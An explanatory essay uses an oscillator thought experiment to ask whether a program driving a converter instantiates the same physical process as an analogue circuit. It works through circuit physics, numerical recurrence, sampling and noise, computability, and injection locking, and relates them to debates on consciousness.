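# The oscillator thought experiment: whether a program driving a converter carries out the same physical process as an analogue device

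## The thought experiment and the question it asks

An oscillator is an electronic circuit whose voltage rises and falls in a regular cycle for as long as it has power. The oscillator thought experiment, a case in the philosophy of mind, compares such a circuit with a digital computer. The computer calculates the same rise and fall as a series of numbers, and a converter turns the numbers into a voltage. Anyone who measures the two outputs finds the same wave. The question is whether the computer and its converter carry out the same physical process as the circuit or only reproduce its output.

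The question matters mainly because a brain is also a physical system full of electrical activity, which a computer could perhaps calculate. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a calculation, however exact, could be conscious. Arguing about brains directly is frustrating because nobody can describe one completely, and each side can suppose that the missing details favour it. A simple oscillator avoids most of this problem because it can be described almost completely.

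### Analogue and digital

Voltage is the electrical push between two points in a circuit, and a voltmeter measures it. In an analogue signal, the voltage follows the quantity of interest, as a microphone's voltage follows air pressure. A digital signal is a list of numbers, one for each separate moment. The University of Waterloo's *The Sound of Math* shows a digital sound recording as a row of disconnected dots, evenly spaced in time, each at one of a fixed number of levels. A digital-to-analogue converter turns a list like that into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter does the reverse.

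*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account in which an analogue representation grows and shrinks with the thing it represents, while a digital one records the digits of a number. When a binary count goes from seven to eight, for example, the digits change from 0111 to 1000. If each 1 is a high voltage, the machine goes from three high voltages to one even though the number has gone up. This account is an alternative to the common shorthand "continuous versus stepped", which Maley (2020) rejects in *Analog Computation and Representation* after looking at how actual analogue computers worked.

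For the oscillator, whether a voltage inside the device rises and falls with the wave seems to matter more than whether the steps are smooth. A programmer can make the steps as fine as they like, but no voltage in the computer's memory will rise and fall with the wave. The sign bit does flip in time with the wave, once every half-cycle, but it only switches between two fixed levels.

### The four devices

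The thought experiment uses a voltage that oscillates between plus one volt and minus one volt, with one cycle every two seconds, which is slow enough for a voltmeter's needle to swing visibly.

In the analogue oscillator, voltage and current themselves rise and fall according to the circuit's physics. The observer touches the voltmeter's probes to the output and watches the needle swing back and forth.

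In the program-only setup, a digital computer calculates the oscillator's successive values and stores them. It has no converter and so no output terminal for the voltmeter. An observer who puts the probes on the memory chip will find voltages that jump between two levels. The observer has to print and plot the stored numbers to see the wave.

The one-way device is the same program driving a converter. Suppose the program supplies a thousand values a second and the converter holds each voltage until the next value arrives. The output then changes in steps, but even where the wave is steepest each step is only about three thousandths of a volt, and the needle swings just as it did on the analogue oscillator. Nothing measures the output, so what happens there does not affect the values the program computes.

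The feedback device adds a sensor, an analogue-to-digital converter that reads the output voltage, and the program uses the reading to compute its next value. If nothing disturbs the output, the voltmeter again shows the same swing. An observer who only watches the needle therefore cannot tell the analogue oscillator, the one-way device and the feedback device apart, and would have to disturb the output to find a difference.

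All of this equipment is fairly ordinary. In *The fine art of (not) doing oscillators*, f4inx advises electronics builders against making an analogue oscillator at all, and recommends using a stable clock, a chip that generates the wave digitally, and a small controller to set the frequency. This combination is more or less the one-way device.

### Is the output the same?

Whether the program and the analogue device produce the same output, whether they carry out the same physical process, and what follows about minds are three separate questions. A voltmeter can answer only the first, but it is easy to infer from matching needle movements that the process is the same, and then to draw a conclusion about minds.

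Deciding whether the two devices have the same output requires a tolerance. The converter's output changes in small steps that a fast enough instrument could detect, although a simple smoothing filter would remove most of them. But two analogue oscillators from the same production line also differ slightly, so requiring a perfect match would rule out even a second copy of the same circuit. Musicians know this variation from analogue synthesisers, which software now imitates. MusicRadar's *Can you spot the difference?*, which sets classic waveforms beside digital emulations, judges one match to be "likely as close as one actual Minimoog is to another". That is about the right standard for the same output, and the one-way device can meet it. The thought experiment assumes that it does.

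### Is the process the same?

Two devices can produce the same output for every input through very different mechanisms. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to detect whether an incoming rhythm has roughly the right frequency. A physical oscillator driven by the rhythm either locks into step with it or drifts, which shows whether the frequency is close enough. A digital circuit has to observe the signal for longer as the required precision gets finer, and it creates and later erases many intermediate records along the way. By the paper's count, the oscillator needs orders of magnitude fewer irreversible steps. The paper is about intelligence, and a count of steps does not support any conclusion about consciousness.

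Whether "unlike" means "a different process" depends on what we count as the same process. Philosophers have three terms for the relations involved.

A system that simulates a process calculates how the process would unfold but need not undergo it. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define external simulation as a case where an observer interprets the states of one system as standing for the states of another. When the program runs on its own, a number in it stands for a voltage of 0.7 because a programmer set it up to be read that way.

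A device instantiates a process when it is a case of that process. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives the example of water swirling in a basin, which is a whirlpool and not a model of one. In the same sense, the analogue oscillator is a case of electrical oscillation. A device can also simulate one process while instantiating another. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes analogue computers whose designers choose an equation and then connect integrators, summers and multipliers so that the hardware obeys it. If the equation is that of a child's swing, the machine simulates the swing while instantiating an oscillation of voltage. So a device shown to simulate something may still be an instance of something interesting.

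Roughly, a physical system implements an abstract computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change in the corresponding order. How much more to require is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the dispute with a logic gate that feeds its output back to its input and so alternates between 0 and 1, which is in effect the simplest possible digital oscillator. On the most permissive account, a rock warming in the morning sun implements this gate, because its successive temperatures can be labelled 0, 1, 0 and so on. Stricter accounts exclude the rock because the sun, rather than the rock's earlier temperature, causes each new temperature. Kanai and Ma likewise require the correspondence to hold across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined, so labelling the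 states of a single run afterwards is not enough.

On the stricter accounts, a computer running the oscillator program implements that program, but it does not follow that the analogue oscillator does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rivers and planetary systems are not computers just because a computer can model them. The same is true of a circuit that oscillates in the way the program describes.

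### Would a difference matter to consciousness?

Phenomenal consciousness is the fact that there is, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, "something it is like" to be a given creature, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or feel the sting of a scraped knee. The oscillator circuit stands in for a rhythm in the brain, though hardly anyone supposes that the circuit itself is conscious. If some experience of a person's depended on such a rhythm, one could ask whether a computed version could replace it, just as one asks about the circuit.

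Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines computational functionalism as the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. On this view, the oscillator's rhythm matters only for its place in a pattern of states and transitions, so a program that implements the right pattern supplies everything that consciousness needs from the rhythm.

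A biological naturalist thinks that consciousness depends on physical or biological features of living nervous systems that computation alone does not supply. For the rhythm, such a feature might be the electrical movement itself, which the program describes but does not undergo. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) argues that what a system does, inside as well as outside, depends on its physical make-up, so a brain has activities that no programming will produce in a computer. Godfrey-Smith rejects the reading that two systems could do exactly the same things and yet differ in consciousness because of what they are made of. On the rival view, as Godfrey-Smith puts it, brains and computers do differ, but the differences do not matter.

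The two camps can agree on every physical fact about the analogue oscillator and the one-way device and still disagree about which of those facts would be necessary for a mind.

The camps' names are also imprecise. Seth's version of biological naturalism restricts consciousness to living systems, which rules out both the analogue oscillator and the computer, since neither is alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. Electrical rhythm isn't, because a bench circuit has it. The thought experiment is therefore a poor test of whether life matters, but a much better test of whether physical dynamics matter. Lerchner's position in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) fits the experiment most closely. Lerchner holds that an artificial system could conceivably be conscious, but only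 because of its specific physical constitution and never because of the program it runs.

Campero and colleagues note that someone can accept that consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny that digital machines can be conscious, on the grounds that the computation has to be analogue. A person with that view would favour the analogue oscillator over the one-way device without rejecting the computational view of consciousness.

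### Why an oscillator

The best-known example in this debate is the philosopher John Searle's simulated storm, which would not make anyone wet. The example is vivid but perhaps too easy, because a computer obviously contains no rain. An oscillator produces a voltage, and a program can also produce a real voltage through a converter. Since both outputs are real, the question becomes how each one produces the voltage.

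An idealised oscillator is also simple enough to describe completely with one short equation, x″ = −ω²x, where x is the voltage, x″ is its acceleration (how quickly its rate of change is itself changing), and ω sets the speed of the cycle. The further the voltage is from zero, the more strongly it accelerates back towards zero. Digital and analogue computers can both run this equation. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) reports transferring a network of such oscillators from digital simulation to an analogue computer. The equation for each oscillator in the network has an added term that makes its swings die away. On the analogue computer, the core of each oscillator is two integrators, a part that reverses the sign, and two settings for ω.

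An oscillator is a relevant example partly because the brain oscillates too. Large groups of neurons fluctuate together in rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp pick up as "brain waves". Researchers at MIT's Picower Institute argue that these waves coordinate millions of neurons and carry out analogue computation. Many other neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products of more important activity, so we can't assume that consciousness depends on them.

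The intuition behind the thought experiment and some of its parts have already been published. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) endorse an argument by Lerchner about robots in which sensors and a converter turn physical forces into numbers, a program processes the numbers, and motors turn the results back into force. The feedback device has the same layout. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that connecting the computation to the world at both ends does not make it any more capable of experience.

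Godfrey-Smith, who comes closer to the oscillator itself, writes that a computer could go through calculations that represent the brain's oscillations, but that this is "not the same as having these rhythms as part of the machine itself". The remark looks hard to dispute for the program alone, since nothing in that machine swings. It is harder to apply to the one-way device, which does have a real rhythm at its output terminal. Godfrey-Smith does not discuss converters, but would probably not accept a wave at the terminal as enough, because the artificial hardware that the essay imagines as an alternative would have something like cell membranes throughout, and the sizes and shapes of its parts would affect how the rhythm keeps going. By that standard, one has to look at what sustains the wave.

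## What happens inside the circuit and inside the computer

It is hard to make a wave slow enough to swing a voltmeter's needle with a coil and a capacitor. With an ordinary one-microfarad (1 µF) capacitor, the circuit would need a coil of about 100,000 henries, but most coils in an electronics catalogue are a fraction of one henry. A circuit that produces 1,000 cycles a second, a little below a soprano's high C, is far easier to build, and the physics is the same.

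### The coil and the capacitor

A capacitor stores charge on two plates, and the voltage between the plates is proportional to the charge. A coil stores energy in the magnetic field around its current, and it opposes any change in that current. Suppose someone charges a 1 µF capacitor to one volt and connects it across a coil of 25.33 millihenries (mH). Two equations describe what follows, with v for the voltage, i for the current leaving the capacitor, C for the size of the capacitor and L for the size of the coil:

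C · dv/dt = −i

L · di/dt = v

The first means that current leaving the capacitor lowers its voltage. The second means that a voltage across the coil makes the current grow. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

v″ = −v / (LC)

This is the idealised oscillator's equation, x″ = −ω²x, with ω equal to 1/√(LC). For these two parts, ω is about 6,283 radians a second, and dividing by 2π gives 1,000 cycles a second. The frequency follows from the sizes of the parts, and no component stores the number 1,000. A capacitor one per cent too large would lower the frequency by about 5 cycles a second.

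Energy moves back and forth between the capacitor and the coil. At one volt the capacitor holds ½Cv², which is 0.5 microjoules (µJ). It discharges through the coil, and after a quarter of a millisecond the voltage is zero, the current has reached its peak of 6.28 milliamps, and the coil's magnetic field holds all 0.5 µJ. The coil keeps the current flowing, which charges the capacitor the other way round until the voltage reaches minus one volt. Then the exchange runs in reverse. Predicting what the circuit will do next requires the current as well as the voltage, because a circuit at zero volts could be either idle or oscillating.

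### Keeping the swing going

The wire of a real coil has resistance, which turns some of the energy into heat on every cycle. With ten ohms of resistance, the peak voltage would fall to 37% of its starting value in about five cycles, and below a thousandth of a volt in 35 milliseconds. To keep oscillating, the circuit needs an active element, such as a transistor, that draws energy from a power supply and adds it in step with the oscillation. To hold the peak at one volt, this element must supply about 0.2 µJ per cycle, or 40% of the energy stored.

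It also has to stop adding energy once the swing is large enough. The Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol described this behaviour in the 1920s, while studying circuits built with vacuum tubes:

v″ − μ(1 − v²/v₀²)v′ + ω²v = 0

The middle term regulates the size of the swing. It adds energy while the voltage is between −v₀ and +v₀, and removes energy outside that range, as friction does. When μ is small, the result is very nearly a pure wave with a peak of 2v₀, so setting v₀ to half a volt gives the one-volt wave. A swing that starts too small grows, and one that starts too large shrinks. On their own, an ideal coil and capacitor would keep swinging at whatever size they started with.

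### The same wave as arithmetic

A program can produce this wave with one line of arithmetic:

x[n+1] = 2cos(θ) · x[n] − x[n−1]

Here n counts the samples. The program produces 48,000 of them a second, a common rate in audio equipment. The angle θ is how far the wave advances between samples. It equals 2π · 1000/48000, or 7.5 degrees, so 48 samples make one cycle. The coefficient 2cos(θ) is about 1.98289. The rule comes from a trigonometric identity. For a wave like this, the value one step ahead plus the value one step behind always equals 2cos(θ) times the present value. The program needs two values to start.

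| n | Time (µs) | Calculation | x[n] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | given | 1.000000 |
| 1 | 20.8 | given | 0.991445 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 1.98289 × 0.991445 − 1.000000 | 0.965926 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 1.98289 × 0.965926 − 0.991445 | 0.923880 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 1.98289 × 0.923880 − 0.965926 | 0.866026 |

The true value at n = 4 is 0.866025, so rounding has already made the last digit wrong. Rounding the coefficient matters more over time. Rounded to five decimal places, the coefficient is 1.98289, which gives a wave of 999.992 cycles a second. This wave falls a full cycle behind in about two minutes. With the sixteen or so digits that computers normally use, the error from rounding the coefficient is less than a tenth of a microvolt after an hour.

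The identity is exact, so the samples lie on the ideal circuit's curve, apart from rounding. Most equations have no such shortcut, and a programmer has to approximate them step by step. Euler's method, the simplest, estimates each change by multiplying the current rate of change by the length of the step. Applied to this oscillator at 48,000 steps a second, it makes the wave grow by 50% every cycle. Updating the slope first, then using the new slope to update the position, stops the growth. The corrected method is the same recurrence with a coefficient of 1.98287, and it runs slightly fast, at 1,000.7 cycles a second.

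The runaway growth points to a real physical difference. A circuit can't gain energy unless something supplies it, but the energy in a program's calculation is only a number, so the program can calculate a wave of a thousand volts as easily as a wave of one volt. The program's two stored numbers may still correspond to the circuit's voltage and current, depending on what such a correspondence requires.

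### Between one sample and the next

A processor running at three billion clock ticks a second has 62,500 ticks between one sample and the next. It needs a small number of them to fetch the two latest values and the coefficient, multiply, subtract, and write the result back to memory. For the rest of the interval it waits or runs other programs. In the analogue circuit, the voltage across the coil and capacitor changes continuously during the same interval, passing through every value between the two samples.

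The computer is also a physical system. Sisini and Sisini (2021), in *The Turing machine of a harmonic oscillator*, describe its evolution as a succession of physical states in its registers and memory, starting from a condition that includes the loaded program. When a transistor switches, its voltage moves continuously from one level to the other, but none of these voltages follows the wave. For example, the computed voltage falls by less than 3% between the second and third rows of the table, but in sixteen-bit form four of the stored bits change from 1 to 0 and one changes from 0 to 1.

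Time also enters the two devices differently. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* describes time in a digital simulation as an abstract quantity. The program would compute the same values even if the processor took an hour over each one. If those values were sent to the converter at 96,000 a second instead of 48,000, they would make a wave of 2,000 cycles a second. A clock sets the pitch at the output, and in most computers the clock is a vibrating quartz crystal. The one-way device therefore contains an oscillator of the analogue kind, but the crystal vibrates thousands or millions of times a second, whatever wave the program is computing.

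All the parts of an analogue computer operate at once, rather than carrying out a sequence of steps. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* gives a program for a harmonic oscillator that consists of the equation, a starting value of 0.42 and an instruction to record the signal. A compiler turns this into settings for switches and coefficients. Once the machine starts, the solution at a given time is a voltage at that time.

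### From a staircase to a smooth wave

Each of the converter's steps lasts 20.8 microseconds at this sampling rate. A step is about 0.13 volts high where the wave is steepest, so the output looks like a staircase before any smoothing.

Sampling loses very little here. According to the sampling theorem, a signal whose frequencies all lie below half the sampling rate is completely determined by its samples. At 48,000 samples a second, that limit is 24,000 cycles a second. A wave of 1,000 cycles a second is well below it, and only one signal within the limit fits the stored values.

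Waves above the limit also fit the samples. A wave of 49,000 cycles a second advances 367.5 degrees between samples, a full turn plus 7.5 degrees, so it has exactly the same values as the 1,000-cycle wave at the sampling moments. A wave of 47,000 cycles falls 7.5 degrees short of a full turn and passes through the same values. The staircase contains both of these unwanted copies, each about 20 millivolts, along with smaller ones at higher frequencies.

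A low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones, removes these copies. A fairly ordinary filter that starts to cut at 5,000 cycles a second would leave about 3 microvolts (µV) of each copy and delay the wave by less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The filter is an analogue circuit whose capacitors charge and discharge 1,000 times a second. In a one-way device with a filter, the wave therefore exists as a changing voltage in several components, not just at the output terminal. But the converter drives those components, and if the program stops, the filter's voltage settles within about a millisecond. The coil and capacitor would also stop oscillating without their power supply, so the need for power does not distinguish the two devices. In the circuit, the coil and capacitor exchange energy, which determines the next voltage, and the supply replaces the energy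 they lose. In the one-way device, the next voltage depends on two numbers in memory, and the converter draws the energy for it from its own supply.

### Whether continuity makes the difference

The computer's filtered output is continuous, and the circuit itself is not continuous at a fine enough scale, so it is too simple to say that the circuit is continuous and the computer is not. Charge comes in electrons, and adding or removing one changes the voltage on a 1 µF capacitor by about 0.16 trillionths of a volt.

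Heat blurs the voltage long before that, because the random motion of charges in any resistance connected to the capacitor makes the capacitor's voltage jitter by √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature the jitter is about 64 nanovolts (nV, billionths of a volt), the change that some 400,000 electrons would produce.

The converter's rounding error can be larger or smaller than the capacitor's thermal noise, depending on the number of bits. A 16-bit converter divides the range from minus one to plus one volt into 65,536 levels about 30.5 µV apart. Its typical rounding error is that spacing divided by √12, or 8.8 µV, which is well over a hundred times the thermal noise. With 24 bits, the typical error is 34 nV, about half the thermal noise.

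These are ideal figures. Real 24-bit converters add their own noise and generally perform more like 20-bit ones, and the active element in a real oscillator also adds noise. Still, the comparison makes continuity a weak basis for distinguishing the computer from the circuit. Someone who thinks the steps disqualify the computer has to explain why they matter even when they are smaller than the circuit's own noise.

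The rounding errors differ from thermal noise in character as well as size. The 48 samples repeat exactly, so their rounding errors repeat too and appear as faint overtones of the wave, whereas thermal noise is a hiss that never repeats. Audio engineers break up the repeating pattern by adding a little random noise before rounding, and anyone who thought irregularity important could do the same to the one-way device.

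### A network built both ways

Real analogue computers are much less precise than a capacitor's thermal noise would allow. The 2025 oscillator network ran on a machine accurate to about ±0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, or roughly five bits rather than twenty-four. The experiment is useful because its researchers ran the same oscillators in both analogue and digital form and measured how well the results matched.

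They first trained a digital model of four damped oscillators to recognise handwritten digits. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, and the model received the brightness of the 784 pixels one after another. Each value pushed on the oscillators, which also pushed on one another. After the last pixel, a stage called a readout turned the positions of the four oscillators into an answer. The model used the repaired version of Euler's method to advance the oscillators, and it classified 59.24% of the digits correctly.

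The researchers then transferred the oscillators' settings to the analogue computer. They had already simplified the model to suit the hardware, for instance by leaving out a nonlinear function that the machine could not perform. A signal generator turned each image into a changing voltage lasting six seconds, and a logger recorded the oscillators' voltages every three milliseconds. They ran all 10,000 test images this way. The analogue runs depended partly on digital ones, because the researchers first ran a digital simulation of each image to set an input strength that would keep the voltages in range.

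In most cases the analogue waves followed the digital ones closely, but when the researchers applied the digital model's readout to the analogue voltages, the result agreed with the digital guess for only 28.39% of the images. To recognise 0, 3, 7 and 9, the readout relied on voltage differences that were too fine for the analogue machine. The researchers then trained a new readout for each system on that system's own data. The analogue network scored 75.50% and the digital one 73.75%, a gap too small to mean much when it comes from one machine.

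So two waves that look alike on a plot can still have different effects on whatever receives them. How closely two outputs must match to count as the same therefore depends partly on what comes next. A coarse copy of a rhythm may be enough for a part of a brain that responds to it only coarsely, but a part that depends on fine differences would need a better copy. In this experiment, the analogue version fell short because it lacked precision. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* explains that this is hard to fix because the energy and chip area an analogue circuit needs can grow exponentially with the number of accurate bits.

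The analogue machine also had no coil. Its integrators were amplifier circuits that added up a voltage over time and drew their energy from a power supply. The machine obeyed much the same equation as the oscillating circuit, but nothing in it corresponded to the 0.5 µJ passing between a capacitor and a magnetic field. The word "analogue" therefore covers more than one physical process, and how much that matters depends on how much detail one uses to describe the devices.

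### When small errors grow

In the ideal coil and capacitor, small voltage errors do not grow, so a circuit that starts a microvolt too high will be a microvolt too high at every later peak. An error in frequency does accumulate, but only in proportion to time. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* reports this kind of drift in a vibrating string simulated on an analogue computer and checked against a digital solution. The two solutions differed by at most 6% of the amplitude over the first period, then drifted gradually out of step over the twenty periods recorded.

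In a chaotic system, small errors multiply. If an error doubles at regular intervals, a disturbance of 64 nV reaches a full volt after about 24 doublings. Going from 16 bits to 24 adds only eight doublings. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* takes an example from the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky in which a particle bounces between mirrors and the error doubles on every round. Predicting one more round requires measuring the starting position twice as accurately.

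The same review also compares analogue and digital runs of the Lorenz system, a set of three linked equations that is the standard example of chaos. The two paths diverged after about 0.29 seconds, but their overall behaviour was similar. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate, was 0.909 on the analogue machine, compared with 0.906 in the literature.

Two copies of the same chaotic circuit would also diverge, because their noise would never match. Divergence between a digital run and an analogue circuit is therefore poor evidence that they are different kinds of process. If the brain's rhythms are chaotic, neither a program nor a second brain built to the same plan could reproduce the future voltages in one person's brain for long.

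### Solutions that no program can compute

Chaos limits how long a simulation can follow a particular run. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published a result that seemed to describe a physical process no program could follow at all.

Mathematicians call a number computable if a program can approximate it to any accuracy requested. Even a very simple circuit can have a voltage that no finite calculation gives exactly. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, give the example of a capacitor discharging through a resistor. If the component values are rational, this is true of its voltage at every rational time after the start. A short program can still approximate the voltage as closely as anyone likes, so it is computable. The same is true of the coil and capacitor.

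Pour-El and Richards proved that a wave spreading through three-dimensional space can start with a computable shape and later have a non-computable one, even though it follows the ordinary wave equation throughout.

In a simpler case from Boche and Pohl, a computable voltage across an ideal capacitor produces a current whose value at time zero is not computable. The current is proportional to the slope of the voltage. A computer can list one by one all the programs that eventually halt, but no program can decide in every case whether a given program will appear on the list. The voltage is a sum of ripples, one for each program in the order listed. Before weighting, every ripple has the same slope at time zero, but later ripples are lower. The number identifying each program sets the weight of its ripple. The voltage is computable because late ripples hardly affect it. Late ripples add as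 much to the slope at time zero as early ones of the same weight, so that slope is not computable, and knowing it accurately would reveal which programs halt. At every other computable time the slope is computable. Boche and Pohl prove that no program can reliably detect such cases in advance.

The same trick works on three-dimensional waves because waves arriving from all directions can focus on a point, where the result depends on the slope of the initial wave as well as its height. The result on a stretched string does not depend on that slope. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives the solution for a string, which averages two shifted copies of the starting shape and adds an integral of the starting velocity. That integral can be calculated, though the calculation may be very slow for some smooth starting data.

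It is hard to see how a real device could use the result. Copeland and Shagrir report two objections from Pitowsky: the starting wave is so intricate that it would hardly arise naturally, and physical measurements give only a limited number of digits. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers ways to build a "wave computer" and finds that none would work. Preparing the exact starting wave would mean satisfying infinitely many conditions. If the device instead approximates the wave's height more and more closely, the later waves need not approach the right answer. Approximating its slope as well would make them do so, but no program can list the slopes to aim for.

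Whether computable waves stay computable also depends on how one measures closeness between waves. Ketland (2000), in *Re: non-computable waves*, summarises a theorem from Pour-El and Richards's own 1989 book that computable waves always evolve into computable waves if the measure is the wave's energy. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, reached a similar result for settings that describe a wave by local averages instead of its value at each point. *Computability of the Solutions to Navier-Stokes Equations via Recursive Approximation* (2019) treats the controversy as settled by such work. Copeland and Shagrir are more cautious. They consider whether a computer could simulate every physical system an open empirical question, and agree with Pitowsky that physical laws do not automatically keep computable things computable.

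Noise makes the problem even less relevant to a real circuit. If a capacitor's voltage jitters by 64 nV, an engineer could not distinguish the special voltage from one with a finite number of ripples, whose slope is computable. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* argues more generally that analogue machines appear to outdo digital ones only if one assumes unlimited precision and noise-free parts. When a calculation has to survive small disturbances, the two kinds of machine can compute exactly the same things.

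The ideal coil and capacitor avoid the difficulty unless someone feeds them such a signal. Without an input, their future depends on the starting voltage and current, and if those are computable, a program can calculate every later voltage to any desired accuracy. Any feature that the circuit has and the one-way device lacks is therefore something other than a wave too complicated to compute.

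## How each device responds when something acts on it

The circuit and the one-way device produce the same wave as long as nobody disturbs the output. They soon behave differently under an intervention, which means changing one part of a system to see what else changes.

### An extra capacitor

If an experimenter connects a second capacitor, of 0.21 µF, across the circuit's own 1 µF capacitor, the two charge and discharge together and behave like a single capacitor of 1.21 µF. The coil's current has more capacitance to charge, so each swing of the voltage takes longer. The frequency is proportional to 1/√(LC), and the square root of 1.21 is 1.1, so the frequency drops from 1,000 cycles a second to about 909. A listener would hear the note fall by a little over one and a half semitones.

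The size of the swing also changes briefly. If the extra capacitor is uncharged and the experimenter connects it at the top of a swing, the stored charge spreads over both capacitors and the voltage falls at once from one volt to 0.83. The active element then builds the swing back up to about a volt over the following cycles.

When the experimenter connects the same capacitor across the output of the one-way device, the frequency stays at 1,000 hertz, because nothing at the terminal feeds back to the clock or the program. The capacitor does lower the peak and delay the wave, by about 1% and about 21 microseconds if the output has a resistance of 100 ohms.

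Even this effect disappears if the output has a buffer, an amplifier that copies the voltage at its input. A buffer draws almost no current from the circuit that feeds it and powers the load from its own supply. Here the extra capacitor draws at most 1.3 milliamps, which an ordinary buffer can provide.

Engineers often put buffers on analogue oscillators too, so that the load doesn't change the frequency. If the experimenter connects the extra capacitor to the buffer's output, the circuit also stays at 1,000 cycles a second. So the experimenter can't distinguish a buffered circuit from the one-way device by testing at the terminal, and would have to open the box and connect the extra capacitor directly across the original one.

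The one-way device has no corresponding place to connect an extra capacitor. Its smoothing filter contains capacitors, but adding capacitance there only weakens and delays the wave. To get 909 cycles a second, someone has to change the clock rate or edit the program, for example by replacing the coefficient 1.98289 with 1.98586.

### Two oscillators side by side

A small signal from outside can make an oscillator circuit adopt the signal's frequency. In *A Study of Injection Pulling and Locking in Oscillators* (2003), the electrical engineer Behzad Razavi introduces this with an example of the same effect in pendulum clocks. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two clocks hanging close together on a wall swung in unison, which he attributed to vibrations passing through the wall.

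Connecting the analogue circuit's output to a neighbouring circuit's through a resistor of about 25,000 ohms is enough to shift the timing of its wave slightly on every cycle. Whenever the two voltages differ, a small current flows through the resistor and adds charge to the analogue circuit's capacitor or removes some. At the peak of a swing, this mostly changes the swing's height, which the active element soon corrects, but as the voltage crosses zero, it moves the crossing earlier or later, and nothing in the circuit corrects that.

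Robert Adler published an equation for this process in 1946. In Razavi's version, with slightly different symbols, it is

dθ/dt = ω₀ − ωₛ − ω_L sin θ

Here θ is how far the circuit's wave is ahead of the incoming signal, ω₀ is the circuit's own frequency and ωₛ is the signal's, both in radians a second. The last term is the push from the signal, and ω_L is its greatest strength:

ω_L = (ω₀ / 2Q) · (Iₛ / I₀)

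Iₛ is the peak current from the signal, and I₀ is the peak current from the active element. Q is higher when the swing would die away more slowly without the active element. It is about 16 for the circuit whose coil has ten ohms of resistance. The 25,000-ohm resistor makes Iₛ about a tenth of I₀. The greatest push is therefore 1,000 divided by twice Q and then by ten, which is about 3.1 cycles a second.

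The circuit has locked to the signal when θ stops changing, which requires sin θ to equal (ω₀ − ωₛ)/ω_L. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit locks only if the two frequencies differ by less than 3.1 cycles a second. If the one-way device supplies a signal at 1,002 cycles a second, the circuit speeds up to match it and lags it by about 40 degrees.

When the neighbour is a second circuit, each circuit shifts the other's timing, so they can synchronise across a frequency difference twice as large as when only one shifts. They settle at the frequency halfway between their own. The table shows what Adler's equation gives for a circuit that runs at 1,000 cycles a second when left alone.

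| Neighbour | Neighbour's frequency alone | Circuit's frequency when connected | Neighbour's frequency when connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second circuit | 1,002 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| One-way device | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| Second circuit | 1,004 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| One-way device | 1,004 | about 1,001.5 on average, without locking | 1,004 |

In the last case, the one-way device pulls the circuit's frequency towards its own but can't lock it there, and one wave gains a full cycle on the other about two and a half times a second. With two one-way devices set to 1,000 and 1,002 hertz, this would happen twice a second for as long as both had power.

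These figures assume a weak connection. Wan, Lai and Roychowdhury (2005) report that measured locking ranges differ significantly from Adler's predictions as the incoming signal gets stronger. Lai and Roychowdhury (2005) also point out that Adler's equation comes from circuits with a coil and capacitor, and doesn't cover the ring oscillators common in digital chips.

One-sided influence also occurs outside computers. Razavi mentions people who lived in isolated bunkers, where their sleep-wake cycles ran longer than a day. When they returned outside, their cycles locked to the Earth's rotation, which did not adjust to them. An analogue oscillator behind a good buffer is as unresponsive to its neighbours as the one-way device, so this unresponsiveness doesn't show that the one-way device's wave is only a calculation.

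Locking also needs more than the idealised equation x″ = −ω²x. Razavi explains that a perfectly linear oscillator cannot lock, because its response to a signal adds to its existing oscillation and both frequencies persist. A real oscillator can lock because its active element adjusts to the size of the swing. For instance, when the signal matches the circuit's own frequency, the signal supplies some of the energy and the active element supplies less. To lock to a neighbour, a program therefore has to solve something like van der Pol's equation.

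### Letting the program measure its output

The feedback device can measure the current that outside parts draw if its sensor reads the voltage at the terminal and a small resistor of known value sits between the buffer and the terminal. When outside parts draw current, the terminal voltage differs slightly from the value the program sent. The average difference over each sampling interval, divided by the resistance, gives the average current. Without the resistor, the sensor would detect very little, because a good buffer holds the voltage at the value sent.

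The program can then include the measured current in its calculation. The circuit's first equation was C · dv/dt = −i. With a current i_out leaving the terminal, it becomes

C · dv/dt = −i − i_out

If the experimenter connects the 0.21 µF capacitor, the current it draws is 0.21 µF · dv/dt. Moving that term to the left gives

(1 µF + 0.21 µF) · dv/dt = −i

This is the equation of the circuit with the extra capacitor, so the feedback device also slows to about 909 cycles a second, even though its program includes no second capacitor. If the program also calculates the active element, the feedback device will lock with a neighbouring circuit, and each will shift the other's frequency. In these two tests, the feedback device behaves like the circuit.

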